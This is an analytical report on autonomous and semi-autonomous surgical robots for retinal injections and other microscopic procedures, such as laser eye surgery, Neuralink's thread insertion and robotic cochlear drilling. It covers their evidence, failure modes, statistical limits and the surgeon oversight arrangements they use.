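The most impressive success rates come from ARISE, a robot from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation. It combines several camera views into one spatial model and weights each sensor by its range, error and sampling speed. *Autonomous robotic intraocular surgery for targeted retinal injections* (Bian, Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on artificial eyes, eyes removed from pigs, and live animals. All 108 injections in the pig eyes and live animals succeeded. The pig eyes received 20 subretinal injections, 20 into the central retinal vein and 20 into branch veins, and the live animals received 16 of each.

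Positioning errors with ARISE were 79.87% lower than in manual surgery and 54.61% lower than with a surgeon-controlled robot. If both figures refer to the same task, errors were about 44% of the manual level with the surgeon-controlled robot and about 20% with ARISE. Most of the improvement, about 56 of the 80 percentage points, would then have come from using a robot at all, and the other 24 from autonomy.

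In the main Johns Hopkins study, *Deep learning–based autonomous retinal vein cannulation in ex vivo porcine eyes* (2025), Zhang, Gehlbach and colleagues used two robots to cannulate retinal veins in removed pig eyes. One robot held a metal needle 100 micrometres wide and the other a small spatula. Three neural networks predicted the direction of movement and detected contact and puncture. The user performed the easier tasks and supervised the robots during the rest.

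The needle entered the vein in 18 of 20 still eyes, and in five of another six that the researchers moved to imitate breathing. The team's archive of data and code (2025) shows that a motorised stage moved these six eyes up and down in a regular wave. A living patient can also move sideways, turn the eye or cough.

The related embryo study compared automation with a "manual" method in which an expert steered the same robot from a keyboard. It reported that automated navigation took 37 seconds on average, compared with 117 for the manual method, and puncture took 27 seconds, compared with 469. This suggests that automation can replace a clumsy way of controlling a robot, but it provides very little evidence about how automation compares with a surgeon operating by hand.

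UCLA's robot, IRISS, has a longer history of automation. *Robotic technology for retinal surgery*, in Retinal Physician, reports that it had already entered artificial veins in silicone eyes without human input. In *High-Precision Surgical Robotic System for Intraocular Procedures*, a newer version formed a bleb in five of six pig eyes. In the sixth, the needle failed to pierce the retina, perhaps because earlier trials had blunted it. The paper's methods section mentions four eyes, but its results cover six.

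The same paper shows why a robot's step size can be a misleading guide to its accuracy. The UCLA arm moves in steps of about 1 micrometre, but even after calibration its tip was typically 53 micrometres, and up to about 170, from the position calculated by the robot's own model. The robot can make very fine corrections, but it needs a live image to guide them.

### Is the 48-rabbit study the same work as ARISE?

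EyeWiki also cites a study of 48 rabbits in which a semi-autonomous robot, which it calls HiPOSuR, succeeded on the first attempt in about 91.7% of subretinal injections. Lian, Xu, Li and colleagues published the study in the *International Journal of Surgery* in December 2025. It is separate from the work on ARISE, whose three live-animal tests, run by a different team, happen to total 48 injections.

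*Artificial Intelligence as a Catalyst for Cell-Based Therapies in Retinal Disease* describes a trial in which researchers randomly assigned 24 rabbits to robotic injection and 24 to manual injection. The first attempt succeeded in 22 rabbits in the robotic group and 9 in the manual group. The trial's design is stronger than most in the field, but nobody has independently repeated the study.

The rabbit study still doesn't isolate the effect of autonomy, because its comparison group had no robot. *Development of Teleoperated Robotic System for Remote Intraocular Microsurgery* reports an experiment in which surgeons steered a robot from a distance throughout. First attempts succeeded in 26 of 27 injections with the robot, compared with 13 of 24 by hand. The 26 of 27 isn't directly comparable with the rabbit study's 22 of 24, because the manual groups also performed differently. But a robot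 with no autonomy achieved a similar result, so the rabbit study gives little reason to attribute its success to automation rather than to a steadier needle.

### Learning from a surgeon's demonstrations

The systems above divide a procedure into steps that engineers have specified. In imitation learning, a network learns to reproduce an expert's recorded movements. *RCM-ACT* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) applied this to removing foreign bodies from the eye, such as metal splinters from grinding accidents. One experienced retinal surgeon gave 30 demonstrations in an artificial eye. The robot then had to pick up a ring 1.22 millimetres across and place it on a larger one.

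The robot completed the task in 11 of 20 trials. The gripper's average error was 0.686 millimetres, nearly all of it in depth (0.675, compared with 0.12 across the image). The robot had two microscope views but no OCT. In five of the nine failures, the gripper closed above the ring. In three, the gripper approached at an angle that missed the ring, after the instrument's pivot had shifted during the trial. In the last, the robot dropped the ring.

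The robot also had to touch three small hollows in the wall of the artificial eye before each trial to correct for changes in the pivot's position. Without this correction, the standard method failed all 20 trials. A patient's eye has no such hollows, and touching the retina to calibrate a robot would be unacceptable, so the team proposes to find landmarks without contact. The team describes the work as a feasibility study.

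Imitation learning has gone further in larger organs. In 2025, another Johns Hopkins team reported on SRT-H, a system that learned from recordings of gallbladder surgery. In eight pig gallbladders removed from the body, it clipped and cut the duct and artery every time without a person taking over. The task has more steps than a single needle insertion, and the software had to choose the next step and recover from small mistakes. But the structures are millimetres wide, so an error of half a millimetre might not matter. Wang, Deng and colleagues argue that the approach behind SRT, its predecessor, does not transfer to foreign bodies in the eye, where the robot needs precise contact and accurate localisation. SRT-H is better evidence that a robot can manage a sequence of surgical steps than that it can work safely at the scale of the retina.

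### How the robots go wrong

The embryo study gives the clearest example of a dangerous software error. The needle entered the vein in 15 of 27 puncture attempts. The network classified 85% of the attempts correctly, but it labelled three of the 12 failures as successes. In a patient, the robot would then have injected a clot-dissolving drug outside the vein. The network also labelled one success as a failure, which could prompt a second puncture in a vein that the needle had already entered.

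These errors matter more than ordinary inaccuracy because the robot uses the same images to act and to check its work. If the needle's shadow hides the vein wall, the software may misplace the needle and then report that it is in the right place. Wang, Zhang and colleagues propose a confidence threshold, so that the robot proceeds only when the network's confidence score is high enough. That would help with doubtful images, but networks can also give high scores to wrong answers.

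Lighting and obstructions also caused problems. In three embryo trials, vessels or membranes hid the needle, and navigation took 215 seconds on average, about six times as long as usual. The researchers trained the networks on images from a single set-up and warn that performance may fall with a different scanner, tissue or light source.

Movement can defeat a robot even when it measures depth well. If the retina moves up and down by *A* micrometres either side of its resting position, and the robot copies that movement with a lag of *φ* degrees, the largest gap between them is

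2 × *A* × sin(*φ*/2)

With a lag of 60 degrees, the gap equals *A*, so the robot does no better than if it had stayed still, and with more lag it does worse. At 15 breaths a minute, 60 degrees is about two-thirds of a second.

*Towards Motion Compensation in Autonomous Robotic Subretinal Injections* (Arikan, Esfandiari and colleagues, 2024) reports that a robot lagged behind simulated movement in removed pig eyes. When the movement had an amplitude of 100 micrometres, the distance between needle and retina deviated by up to 200 micrometres. That is twice the amplitude, as expected when lag makes the robot move in exactly the wrong direction. When the amplitude was 25 micrometres, the distance deviated by more than 80. Lag alone could account for only 50, so there must have been some other error as well. During injections, the needle drifted off target and released fluid into the vitreous.

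The later Johns Hopkins result, five successes in six moving eyes, is encouraging by comparison, but the tasks differ, and six eyes are too few to show that the team has solved the problem.

Some failures come from the instrument rather than the software. A blunt needle, as in the UCLA experiment, presses the retina down without piercing it. If the needle then breaks through suddenly, the stored pressure could carry the tip too deep. A robot that measures force can detect the build-up, whereas one that relies on images has to recognise it from the shape of the retina.

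### How rare could a failure be?

A perfect record over a small number of attempts is compatible with a fairly high failure rate. If a robot fails in a proportion *f* of cases, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)ⁿ. To find the largest failure rate that is still reasonably plausible, we set this probability to 5% and solve for *f*:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For the 16 subretinal injections that ARISE performed in live animals, this gives about 17%. A robot that fails one time in six would still have about a 5% chance of completing all 16 without a failure. The table applies the same standard to the other experiments, using the binomial distribution where there were failures.

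| Experiment | Task | Successes | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bian and colleagues (ARISE) | Subretinal injection, removed pig eyes | 20 of 20 | 14% |
| Bian and colleagues (ARISE) | Subretinal injection, live animals | 16 of 16 | 17% |
| Lian and colleagues (HiPOSuR) | Subretinal injection at the first attempt, rabbits | 22 of 24 | 24% |
| De Smet and colleagues | Preset vein piercing, live pigs | 9 of 9 | 28% |
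| Arikan, Zhang and colleagues | Subretinal injection, removed pig eyes | 18 of 20 | 28% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vein cannulation, still pig eyes | 18 of 20 | 28% |
| SRT-H | Clipping and cutting, removed pig gallbladders | 8 of 8 | 31% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Vein cannulation, moving pig eyes | 5 of 6 | 58% |
| *High-Precision Surgical Robotic System for Intraocular Procedures* (IRISS) | Subretinal injection, removed pig eyes | 5 of 6 | 58% |
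| Wang, Deng and colleagues | Moving a ring in an artificial eye | 11 of 20 | 65% |

These are upper bounds, so the true rates could be much lower. Pooling all 48 of ARISE's live-animal injections lowers the bound to about 6%, provided that injecting under the retina is as difficult as injecting into a vein. The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Several injections in the same animal would be weaker evidence than the same number in different animals.

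Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take 299 attempts without a failure. Endophthalmitis, a serious infection inside the eye, occurs in less than 0.05% of vitrectomies, according to EyeWiki. Showing that a robot's rate is also below 0.05% would take nearly 6,000 operations without a case, which is impractical. Even with a good clinical trial, the rarest harms would be found only after the robot was on sale.

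The success rates also do not measure how often the robots cause harm. The UCLA needle that did not pierce the retina may have done little damage, and a surgeon could have replaced it. But a bleb can form even if the needle has injured cells on the way in.

### From a healthy pig to a sick patient

The patients who need these injections have diseased retinas, but Arikan, Zhang and colleagues note that their target layer is based on the anatomy of a healthy one. They add that detachments, existing blebs or inherited retinal disease may change both the injection site and the technique. Retinal gene therapy is mainly aimed at inherited disease. If the retina has thinned, a fixed percentage of its thickness leaves fewer micrometres for error, and the network may mislabel layers that have lost their usual appearance.

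Pig eyes differ from human eyes even when both are healthy. They have no macula or fovea, the central region where an error would damage a patient's sight the most, and removed eyes often have partly detached retinas (*Curvature-corrected retinal registration of diagnostic OCT with instrument-integrated OCT*). *iOCT-guided simulated subretinal injections* adds that the retina sticks to the pigment epithelium differently in living eyes. That could change how much pressure it takes to raise a bleb, and so how likely the retina is to tear.

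Removed eyes also don't bleed. In a patient, blood from a punctured vein can block both the microscope's light and the OCT beam, hiding the needle just when the software has to determine whether it is in the vein. Some patients need an injection because blood has already collected under the retina. Live-animal experiments come closer to these conditions. De Smet and colleagues went further than most by blocking the pigs' veins first, but they used a laser and a light-sensitive dye in animals without long-standing disease.

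The view inside a removed eye is also often unusually clear. A UCLA team and Arikan, Zhang and colleagues cut away the front half of the eye, leaving no cornea or lens to distort the image. Patients may have scars or cataracts that obscure the view. *Robotising vitreoretinal surgeries* describes an early series with a surgeon-controlled robot in which a cataract hid the tip of the cannula, and the surgeons completed two of three injections. Surgeons can stop when they can't see well enough. An autonomous robot must also be able to detect when its image is too poor to use, but few of these experiments tested that.

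Movement is harder to leave out because retinal surgeons often operate on patients who are sedated but awake. In *Head-mounted surgical robots are an enabling technology for subretinal injections*, Posselli, Hwang and colleagues point out that head movement is common in eye surgery but that evaluations of robots often omit it. They mount the robot on the patient's head so that the two move together. This removes much of the problem mechanically and leaves less movement for software to predict, although the eye can still turn in its socket.

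UCLA's team is more optimistic about automating eye surgery. It argues that the eye's closed shell and regulated pressure keep the anatomy in place, so engineers can treat the eye as a structured environment as long as the anatomy hardly changes between scans. The argument is more convincing for the lens than for the retina, which dents under the needle and lifts during the injection.

The retina cannot regenerate, which also limits what a robot can do after an error. The embryo system retries after a missed puncture, but each retry in a patient could leave another hole. First-attempt success, as in the rabbit study, is therefore a more useful measure than eventual success. These experiments were not designed to test whether a watching surgeon could stop an error before it caused permanent damage.

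### Does better placement save sight?

Most of these studies measured where the needle went, whether a bleb formed or how much fluid leaked. Patients care about their sight, which cannot be tested in a removed pig eye. Healthy live animals have no lost sight to recover, so experiments on them cannot show whether the surgery restores vision.

Treatment requires accurate placement, but it can still fail if the drug does not work, the bleb stretches the fovea, or the light-sensing cells are already dead. Patel and colleagues describe an experiment on 72 removed pig eyes in which a surgeon-controlled robot cut leakage into the vitreous from 66.7% to 14.3%, but complication rates did not differ significantly from those of manual injection.

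In vein cannulation, even more has to happen between placing the needle and helping the patient. *Robotising vitreoretinal surgeries* reports that after manual vein surgery in 2007, 46.2% of patients developed neovascular glaucoma (high eye pressure caused by abnormal new vessels), 23.1% had a retinal detachment and 15.4% had a painful, shrunken eye. The review concludes that the operation far exceeds the limits of manual surgery. Unsteady hands may well have contributed, but a blocked retinal vein can itself cause neovascular glaucoma, so perfect needle placement might not have prevented all of these outcomes.

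### The case for moving on to patients

The developers mainly argue that autonomy could make good surgery more consistent and more widely available. Bian and colleagues expect it to reduce variation, shorten training and allow operations in remote or extreme environments. They conclude that their results demonstrate clinical feasibility. Uday Devgan, who has operated on patients with a partly automated cataract robot, similarly says in Krader's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* that a robot could equalise outcomes by bringing every surgeon up to the level of the best.

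Peiyao Zhang, first author on the Johns Hopkins pig-eye study, says the networks embed specialist knowledge, so clinicians without highly specialised training might match experienced surgeons. But ICT&health's *Autonomous robot takes a step towards high precision eye surgery* (2026), which quotes Zhang, says the system still needs tests in live animals before human trials. That order seems right, because the system's published results come from removed eyes.

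A robot's consistency is an advantage if its actions are correct. A network that misreads thin retinas would make the same mistake in every patient who has one, whereas a surgeon's hand errs in a different direction each time. The argument that robots could widen access to surgery also has a gap, because a clinic without a retinal surgeon has no one who can rescue the operation when the robot fails.

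Remote control may offer some of the same access without autonomy. EyeWiki describes a surgeon who operated a robot from about 4,000 kilometres away to inject a clot-dissolving drug under a patient's retina. This is a single case, and it still required a specialist's time, which an autonomous robot might eventually save.

The argument for human trials of autonomous robots is stronger for vein cannulation than for subretinal injection. Surgeons can already perform subretinal injections by hand, and surgeon-controlled robots make them steadier, so an autonomous system would have to beat a reasonably good alternative. Manual cannulation is so difficult that it never became a standard treatment. However, the KU Leuven team managed it in four patients with a robot that the surgeon guided by hand, so a trial would need to compare the autonomous robot with both a surgeon-controlled one and the usual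 drug treatment.

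## Which microscopic procedures already run automatically in patients?

Machines already reshape the cornea, drill through the bone behind the ear, punch out hair follicles and insert electrodes into the brain without a person guiding each movement by hand. Laser eye surgery is routine, and a hair-harvesting robot has been on the US market since 2011. Robotic drilling for hearing implants is still uncommon, and the robot that inserts electrodes is experimental. In every case, a person sets or approves the plan before the machine touches tissue, and the machine performs one short part of the operation.

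### Laser eye surgery

LASIK, the best-known operation for short sight, uses two lasers. A femtosecond laser, which fires extremely short pulses, cuts a thin flap in the cornea, the clear front of the eye. The surgeon lifts the flap by hand. An excimer laser, which uses ultraviolet light, then removes some of the tissue underneath to change how the cornea bends light. Finally, the surgeon lays the flap back down.

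The surgeon's main decisions come before either laser fires. From measurements of the eye, the surgeon chooses the correction and the width of the treated zone, and software converts these into a pattern of pulses. The Munnerlyn formula, a standard approximation, gives the depth of tissue removed at the centre:

depth in micrometres ≈ *D* × *S*² / 3

Here *D* is the correction in dioptres, the unit of lens strength, and *S* is the width of the zone in millimetres. Correcting 4 dioptres across a 6-millimetre zone removes about 48 micrometres from a cornea that is typically about 540 micrometres thick. The surgeon can therefore check beforehand that enough cornea will remain.

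Before the laser cuts the flap, the surgeon docks the eye by holding it with a suction ring and pressing a glass surface against the cornea. The glass keeps the eye still and gives the laser a fixed surface from which to measure depth. If the suction breaks, the laser stops automatically, and the surgeon either docks the eye again or postpones the operation.

The excimer laser works on an eye that can still move. The patient looks at a light while a camera follows the pupil hundreds of times a second, and mirrors redirect the beam. The tracking always lags slightly, so a pulse lands off target by roughly

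eye speed × delay

If the eye moved at 10 millimetres per second, a delay of 5 milliseconds would make a pulse land 50 micrometres off target. The laser pauses if the eye moves outside the tracker's range and stops when the surgeon releases a foot pedal. Each pulse removes only about a quarter of a micrometre, so the laser can stop at almost any point and later continue from there.

Femtosecond lasers also perform part of some cataract operations. After docking, OCT shows the cornea and lens, and software outlines where to cut. The surgeon checks the outlines and can move them. The laser then cuts a round opening in the capsule (the thin membrane around the lens) and splits the clouded lens into pieces. It stops a safe distance short of the back of the capsule, which must stay intact to hold the new lens. The surgeon removes the pieces and puts in the artificial lens by hand.

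Large trials found little benefit from automating these cuts. FEMCAT, a randomised trial in five French hospitals published in 2020, compared 704 eyes that had laser-assisted surgery with 685 that had manual surgery, without patients knowing which they had received. Surgery succeeded in 41.1% of the laser group and 43.6% of the manual group, by a combined measure of complications, vision and refractive error, and the laser cost more. FACT, a British trial with 785 patients, found practically the same unaided distance vision in both groups after three months. The laser probably did little to improve patients' sight because surgeons already make a good opening in the capsule by hand.

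### How Neuralink's robot places its threads

Neuralink makes a brain implant that lets paralysed people control a computer. According to *Implanted cortical neuroprosthetics for speech and movement restoration*, the implant has 1,024 electrodes on 64 flexible threads, which a robot inserts into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The threads should irritate the brain less than rigid electrodes, but they are too floppy to push in without support.

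The fullest technical account of the robot is an early paper, *An Integrated Brain-Machine Interface Platform With Thousands of Channels* (Musk, 2019), which describes a version the company tested in rats. Each thread was 4 to 6 micrometres thick and ended in a loop measuring 16 by 50 micrometres. The robot hooked this loop with a needle about 24 micrometres wide, carried the thread to the brain, pushed it in, and pulled the needle out fast enough to leave the thread behind.

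Violet light made the thread material glow, so software could find the loop and guide the needle through it with an error of less than a micrometre. Under green light, stereo cameras estimated the position of the brain's surface. Other cameras monitored the needle as it went in, and the robot used landmarks on the skull to relate each insertion site to the anatomy.

People selected all the sites in advance with planning software, which arranged the paths to limit tangling and strain on the threads. Placing each thread separately made it possible to avoid blood vessels. A rigid block of electrodes cannot be placed this way because its needles are a fixed distance apart.

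The robot had an automatic mode that could insert six threads a minute, but the surgeon kept full control and could adjust a thread's position before each insertion. Over 19 operations, 87.1% of insertions succeeded on average. With manual adjustments to avoid tiny vessels, insertion took about 45 minutes at 29.6 electrodes a minute. That was less than a sixth of the automatic mode's top speed of 192 electrodes a minute, so detailed human checking may have taken up much of the time.

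By 2022 Neuralink was demonstrating a faster process on a gelatine brain, an easier target because it has no blood vessels to avoid. Freethink's *Watch a Neuralink robot insert electrodes into a dummy brain* describes the robot placing 64 threads in about 15 minutes, or one every 14 seconds.

Even a very reliable insertion leaves some risk when a robot repeats it 64 times. If each insertion has a probability *p* of damaging an important vessel, and the insertions are independent, the probability of at least one such injury is

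1 − (1 − *p*)⁶⁴

This comes to about 6% if *p* is 0.1% and about 47% if *p* is 1%. These values of *p* are illustrative, and many small bleeds would do no noticeable harm. Cameras also miss the finer vessels below the surface, so steering around the visible ones cannot eliminate the risk.

In May 2026 Neuralink presented a newer version of the robot. It has eight cameras, OCT scanners and five axes of movement, according to Infobae's *Neuralink, empresa de Elon Musk, construye un robot para colocar implantes cerebrales* (2026). Some other outlets describe all eight as OCT cameras. Heartbeat and breathing constantly shift the brain slightly. To follow this movement, the robot builds a three-dimensional map and updates its coordinates in real time, according to GeekWeek's *Robot Neuralink zmienia chirurgię mózgu. Musk chce leczyć setki pacjentów*.

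GeekWeek adds that the company hopes to reach much deeper structures, for instance to treat Parkinson's disease or epilepsy. OCT images only the top millimetre or two of brain tissue, so it could not show most of the vessels on the way to those structures. Surgeons would need other scans to plan a path around those vessels.

### What the surgeon does, and the first insertion through the dura

The robot performs the middle part of an otherwise ordinary brain operation. Vance's *The Merge* recounts that when Noland Arbaugh became the first person to receive the implant, in Phoenix in January 2024, a surgeon removed a circle of skull before the robot inserted the threads. Surgeons also used to cut away part of the dura, the leathery membrane over the brain, so that the robot could see and reach the surface. Neurosurgeons watch the whole insertion and can intervene if a technical or physiological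 problem occurs, according to 24tv.ua's *Neuralink створила робота для операцій на мозку з надточною навігацією*.

In May 2026, a team at Toronto Western Hospital left the dura in place for the first time, and the robot pushed the threads straight through the membrane. According to Wexler, in *Neuralink tests brain implant approach that leaves protective layer intact*, the surgeon was Andres Lozano and the operation was part of CAN-PRIME, the trial's Canadian arm.

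This required a stronger needle and a different way to see. The dura can be more than ten times as thick as a thread, so Neuralink thickened the needle slightly so it wouldn't bend or break. The company practised hundreds of times on artificial dura that imitated the real membrane's thickness and resistance.

The intact dura also hides the vessels and the surface of the brain. According to DonanımHaber's *Elon Musk’ın beyin çipi şirketinden tarihi başarı*, the team injected a dye, indocyanine green, into the patient's bloodstream and used infrared light to make the vessels visible through the membrane. OCT measured the gap between the dura and the cortex so the robot could place the threads at the right depth while the brain moved underneath.

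The participant was moving a cursor by thought within an hour of surgery, and Neuralink says recovery is going as expected. The cursor control shows that enough electrodes were picking up useful signals, but not whether the needle caused small bleeds or whether the threads will stay in place. The result also comes from only one patient. Leaving the dura closed could well lower the risk of infection, as the company expects, but it may also make bleeding underneath harder to notice and treat.

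### The "almost entirely automated" operation

On 31 December 2025, Musk wrote that Neuralink would move to an "almost entirely automated surgical procedure in 2026". In the same post, reproduced by TechSpot, he also promised high-volume production and threads that go through the dura. According to Freethink, his larger aim in 2020 was a robot that would make the incision, remove the skull, insert the electrodes, place the device and close the wound.

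Of those five stages, published accounts of operations up to December 2026 describe the robot performing only one, inserting the electrodes. The Toronto team kept the promise about the dura, but a surgeon still has to saw a hole in the skull, as Road to VR's *Elon Musk’s Brain-chip Startup Aims for Scalability with New Transdural Procedure* points out. The team also left out a manual step instead of automating it, in line with Neuralink's slogan, "the best step is no step". Leaving out steps may be the more sensible way to simplify surgery, but the operation is still some way from being almost entirely automated.

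Publicly reported patient numbers have also grown more slowly than planned. GeekWeek reported a plan to reach several hundred patients during 2026. According to Reuters' *Elon Musk's Neuralink says it has 21 participants enrolled in trials* (2026), the company had 21 participants worldwide in January, up from 12 the previous September. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), a running summary of the company's announcements, still gave 21 as the latest worldwide figure at the end of October. No regulator has approved the implant, and the trials are also testing the robot. UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*, from the British trial site, describes both as investigational devices.

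Christine Odabashian, who led Neuralink's insertion hardware team, compared the robot's future to the history of laser eye surgery, in which the laser began with the core step and gradually took over more from the surgeon. The comparison fairly describes how automation spreads, but eye surgeons could observe the results of each change in very large numbers of patients, and Neuralink has had far fewer patients so far.

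### The threads that came out

In the weeks after Arbaugh's operation, some of the threads pulled out of his brain and the implant lost working electrodes. GeekWeek puts the loss at 85% of the threads. His cursor control became slower and less accurate, but it improved beyond its original level after Neuralink changed the software that interprets the signals. The company did not say at the time why the threads had pulled out, according to Popular Science's *Neuralink admits patient’s brain implant is partially ‘retracted’*.

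The robot might have contributed, for example by placing threads too shallowly. But a thread can come loose even after a perfect insertion. Each thread runs from the brain to an implant fixed in the skull, so any movement of the brain relative to the skull pulls on it. The brain can shift after surgery as air and fluid leave the skull. If the robot put every thread where the plan specified, the fault may have been in the planned depth or the thread's design.

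Tesla Mag reports that the signal improved in 18 of the next 20 participants after Neuralink made changes in response. This is encouraging, but the figure comes from Neuralink and doesn't show which change helped.

Neuralink also says it has recorded no serious device-related adverse events. Even if that holds for all 21 participants, the rate of such events could still be as high as about 13%, by the calculation used earlier for animal experiments. In October 2025 the company submitted results from its first three patients to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to PYMNTS's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Sends Human Trial Data for Peer Review* (2025).

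A year later, Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, still found the safety evidence for such implants fragmented. Patient groups are small and sometimes overlap, long-term follow-up is incomplete, and researchers have examined few implants after removal. Tu argues that no single test can establish long-term safety. A count of the robot's successful insertions at the end of an operation should therefore be read alongside scans, device checks and the patient's condition months later.

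### Drilling to the inner ear

A cochlear implant restores some hearing by stimulating the auditory nerve inside the cochlea, the spiral organ of hearing. To reach the cochlea, surgeons normally remove much of the bone behind the ear until they can identify the facial nerve, then work through a narrow gap beside it. Damage to the facial nerve can paralyse one side of the face. A robot can instead drill a single thin tunnel through the gap, but then nobody sees the nerve directly.

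Engineers and surgeons in Bern developed a robot that automatically drills a straight path into the skull. The surgical team first puts small screws into the skull as reference points and takes a CT scan, on which the surgeon plans the path. A headrest holds the head, and a camera tracks a marker attached to the bone so that the robot can correct for any remaining movement. The robot drills in short steps, withdrawing between them to clear debris and let the bone cool.

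A drill 1.8 millimetres across leaves 0.35 millimetres on each side if it runs exactly down the middle of a gap 2.5 millimetres wide. Tests on human head specimens in 2013 found an average error of 0.15 millimetres at the target, with a standard deviation of 0.08. An error two standard deviations above the average would be 0.31 millimetres, nearly all of the margin. Some patients have narrower gaps and are not suitable for the robot.

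The team therefore stops before the drill passes the nerve and scans the head again to see where the tunnel is. A probe in the tunnel also delivers small electrical pulses while sensors record the muscles of the face. If a weak pulse makes the face twitch, the nerve is close, and the surgeon can abandon the tunnel.

*Instrument flight to the inner ear* (Weber and colleagues, 2017) compares this to flying through cloud on instruments. The system also estimates the drill's position by comparing the force on the drill with the bone density on the scan. The checks rely on different physical signals, so one fault is unlikely to make them all wrong. This is a considerable advantage over the experimental vein-puncturing robot described earlier, which used the same images to steer the needle and to judge whether the puncture had succeeded.

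*Robotic middle ear access for cochlear implantation* (Caversaccio et al., 2019) reported the first nine patients. The robot drilled as far as the checkpoint in all nine, but in three the surgeons then changed to conventional surgery for safety reasons. All nine received their implants, and none lost facial nerve function. That conversion rate is high for a finished product, but it shows that surgeons used the checkpoint to stop. The surgeons made the final opening into the cochlea and inserted the electrode themselves.

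Another machine, the iotaSOFT system from the US company iotaMotion, automates the insertion. Its small motorised drive feeds the electrode into the cochlea at a slow, constant speed, which may reduce damage to any hearing the patient has left. At 0.1 millimetres per second, a 25-millimetre electrode takes just over four minutes to insert, and a hand cannot move that slowly and stay smooth. The surgeon still opens a path to the cochlea, lines up the drive, and starts and stops it.

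Lee and colleagues classify iotaSOFT as Level 1 on the LASR scale. That seems a little low, since a motor rather than the surgeon's hand advances the electrode, but the surgeon still controls whether it moves. A robot that drills along a path the surgeon drew fits Level 2 more clearly.

### Harvesting hair follicles

ARTAS, the hair-transplant robot, removes follicles from the back of the scalp so that staff can implant them elsewhere. It is one of the three Level 3 robots that Lee and colleagues found on the US market. The physician chooses the area to harvest and the settings. Cameras then find individual follicles, and software selects which to take and, because hair grows at a slant, the angle of the punch. The robot follows small movements of the patient's head and repeats the cycle hundreds of times or more.

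The software selects targets here, which corneal lasers and the Bern drill don't do. The physician approves the harvest area and the rules for harvesting, not each follicle. The physician can also inspect the first grafts and change the depth or angle if the punch is cutting through roots. Staff can pause the robot between punches.

A small error in the settings would spoil many grafts if nobody checked them. At a damage rate of 5%, a session of 1,000 grafts would lose 50.

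Lee and colleagues also found that the manufacturer advertises ARTAS as using machine learning, but that the term doesn't appear in the robot's summary documents at the US Food and Drug Administration. They did not investigate this discrepancy, which matters because a physician checking the robot's choices should know whether its software follows fixed rules or patterns learned from data.

### Is laser eye surgery Level 4?

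Gumbs and colleagues rate laser eye surgery Level 4, while Lee and colleagues found no US-cleared surgical robot above Level 3. The two classifications use different definitions and cover different devices, so these findings do not necessarily conflict.

Gumbs and colleagues judge autonomy mainly by who carries out the cutting. They count the lasers as autonomous because, once the surgeon has set the parameters and docked the eye, the lasers execute a programmed sequence under supervision. They acknowledge that this autonomy is programmed rather than learned. They also describe heart pacemakers as Level 5 "in all but name", because these devices sense, decide and act for years without a clinician.

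A system's LASR level also depends on who makes the plan. At Level 4, the robot must select the plan and be able to complete the procedure alone. A laser that applies a correction chosen by the surgeon is closer to Level 2. If software works out a treatment from a detailed map of the cornea and the surgeon may revise it, the system is arguably Level 3. Neither arrangement is Level 4, and in LASIK the surgeon also has to lift the flap between the two laser steps.

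Lee and colleagues might have missed the excimer lasers used for LASIK in any case. They searched two FDA databases, for the 510(k) and De Novo routes to market, and looked for the word "robot" in a register of device identifiers. These lasers reach the US market by premarket approval, a stricter route that the search did not cover. The review also required a computer-controlled mechanical part that moves an instrument, and it excluded robotic radiotherapy because that needs no incision. Gumbs and colleagues, by contrast, count radiosurgery of the brain among their Level 4 examples.

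However, the difference in coverage cannot explain everything. Both groups cover bone-milling robots but give them different levels, a disagreement purely about the definition.

Gumbs and colleagues are right that surgeons and patients have long accepted machines that cut tissue without a hand guiding them. But their use of Level 4 groups a laser that follows a surgeon's prescription with a robot that would choose where to inject a diseased retina. The laser's long record is good evidence that a machine can safely carry out a fixed plan, but very little evidence that a machine can be trusted to make one. LASR's stricter definition is therefore more useful here.

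### What the accepted procedures have in common

The established machines work under conditions that make automation much easier. The table sets them beside the two less established ones.

| Procedure | How the machine keeps its place | Who sets the plan | Where it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corneal flap and cataract laser | Suction holds the eye against glass | Surgeon, with software outlines for cataracts | Between pulses; the surgeon can dock again, postpone or continue by hand |
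| Excimer laser | Camera tracks the pupil | Surgeon chooses the correction; software calculates the pulses | Between pulses, then resume |
| ARTAS | Cameras track the scalp | Physician sets the area and rules; software picks follicles | Between punches |
| Bern cochlear drill | Headrest, bone screws and tracking camera | Surgeon, on a CT scan | Between drilling steps and at a check before the nerve |
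| Neuralink's robot | Cameras and OCT track the moving brain | People choose the sites with planning software, as described in 2019 | Between threads |

The cochlear drill's main advantage is that bone keeps its shape, so a scan taken before drilling remains accurate as long as the robot can locate the skull. The cornea is softer, but suction flattens it against a surface of known position. The retina moves during a subretinal injection, so a plan can be out of date within a second.

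These procedures are also safer to stop than inserting a needle into the retina. When a laser switches off, nothing remains in the eye, and a drill can back out along its own tunnel. A needle that stops halfway through the retina can tear it if the patient's eye moves. Withdrawing the needle avoids this but leaves a hole and an unfinished treatment.

Because the robot's task is narrow, the surgeon can also usually finish the operation without it. Cataract surgeons can open the capsule by hand if docking fails, and the Bern surgeons completed three operations conventionally. Neuralink's surgeons cannot place the threads by hand, but they can leave some out. The implant tolerates this well, as Arbaugh showed by regaining cursor control with only a fraction of the threads. A single injection of gene therapy under the retina has no such redundancy, so the robot or the surgeon must deliver it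 correctly.

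## What oversight arrangements are used during an operation?

Surgeons and engineers have nine main tools for overseeing a robot during an operation. Each guards against a different failure, so most systems combine several. On patients' retinas, surgeons already use depth limits and manual takeover, and small studies have tested distance alarms. Robots that autonomously determine when to stop inside the retina exist only in the laboratory.

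| Tool | Failure it should prevent | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of the plan | A wrong target, depth or path | In use for eye lasers, hair harvesting and cochlear drilling; research only for retinal needles |
| Confirmation before an irreversible step | Acting on a plan that no longer fits the tissue | In use for cochlear drilling; research only for retinal needles |
| Pedal that must stay pressed | Movement that continues after the surgeon wants it to stop | In use for excimer lasers |
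| Virtual fixture | Entering a forbidden region or leaving a path | In use on a retinal robot |
| Limit on force or speed | Tearing tissue, or moving too fast to correct | Speed damping tested in patients; force limits for the retina are research only |
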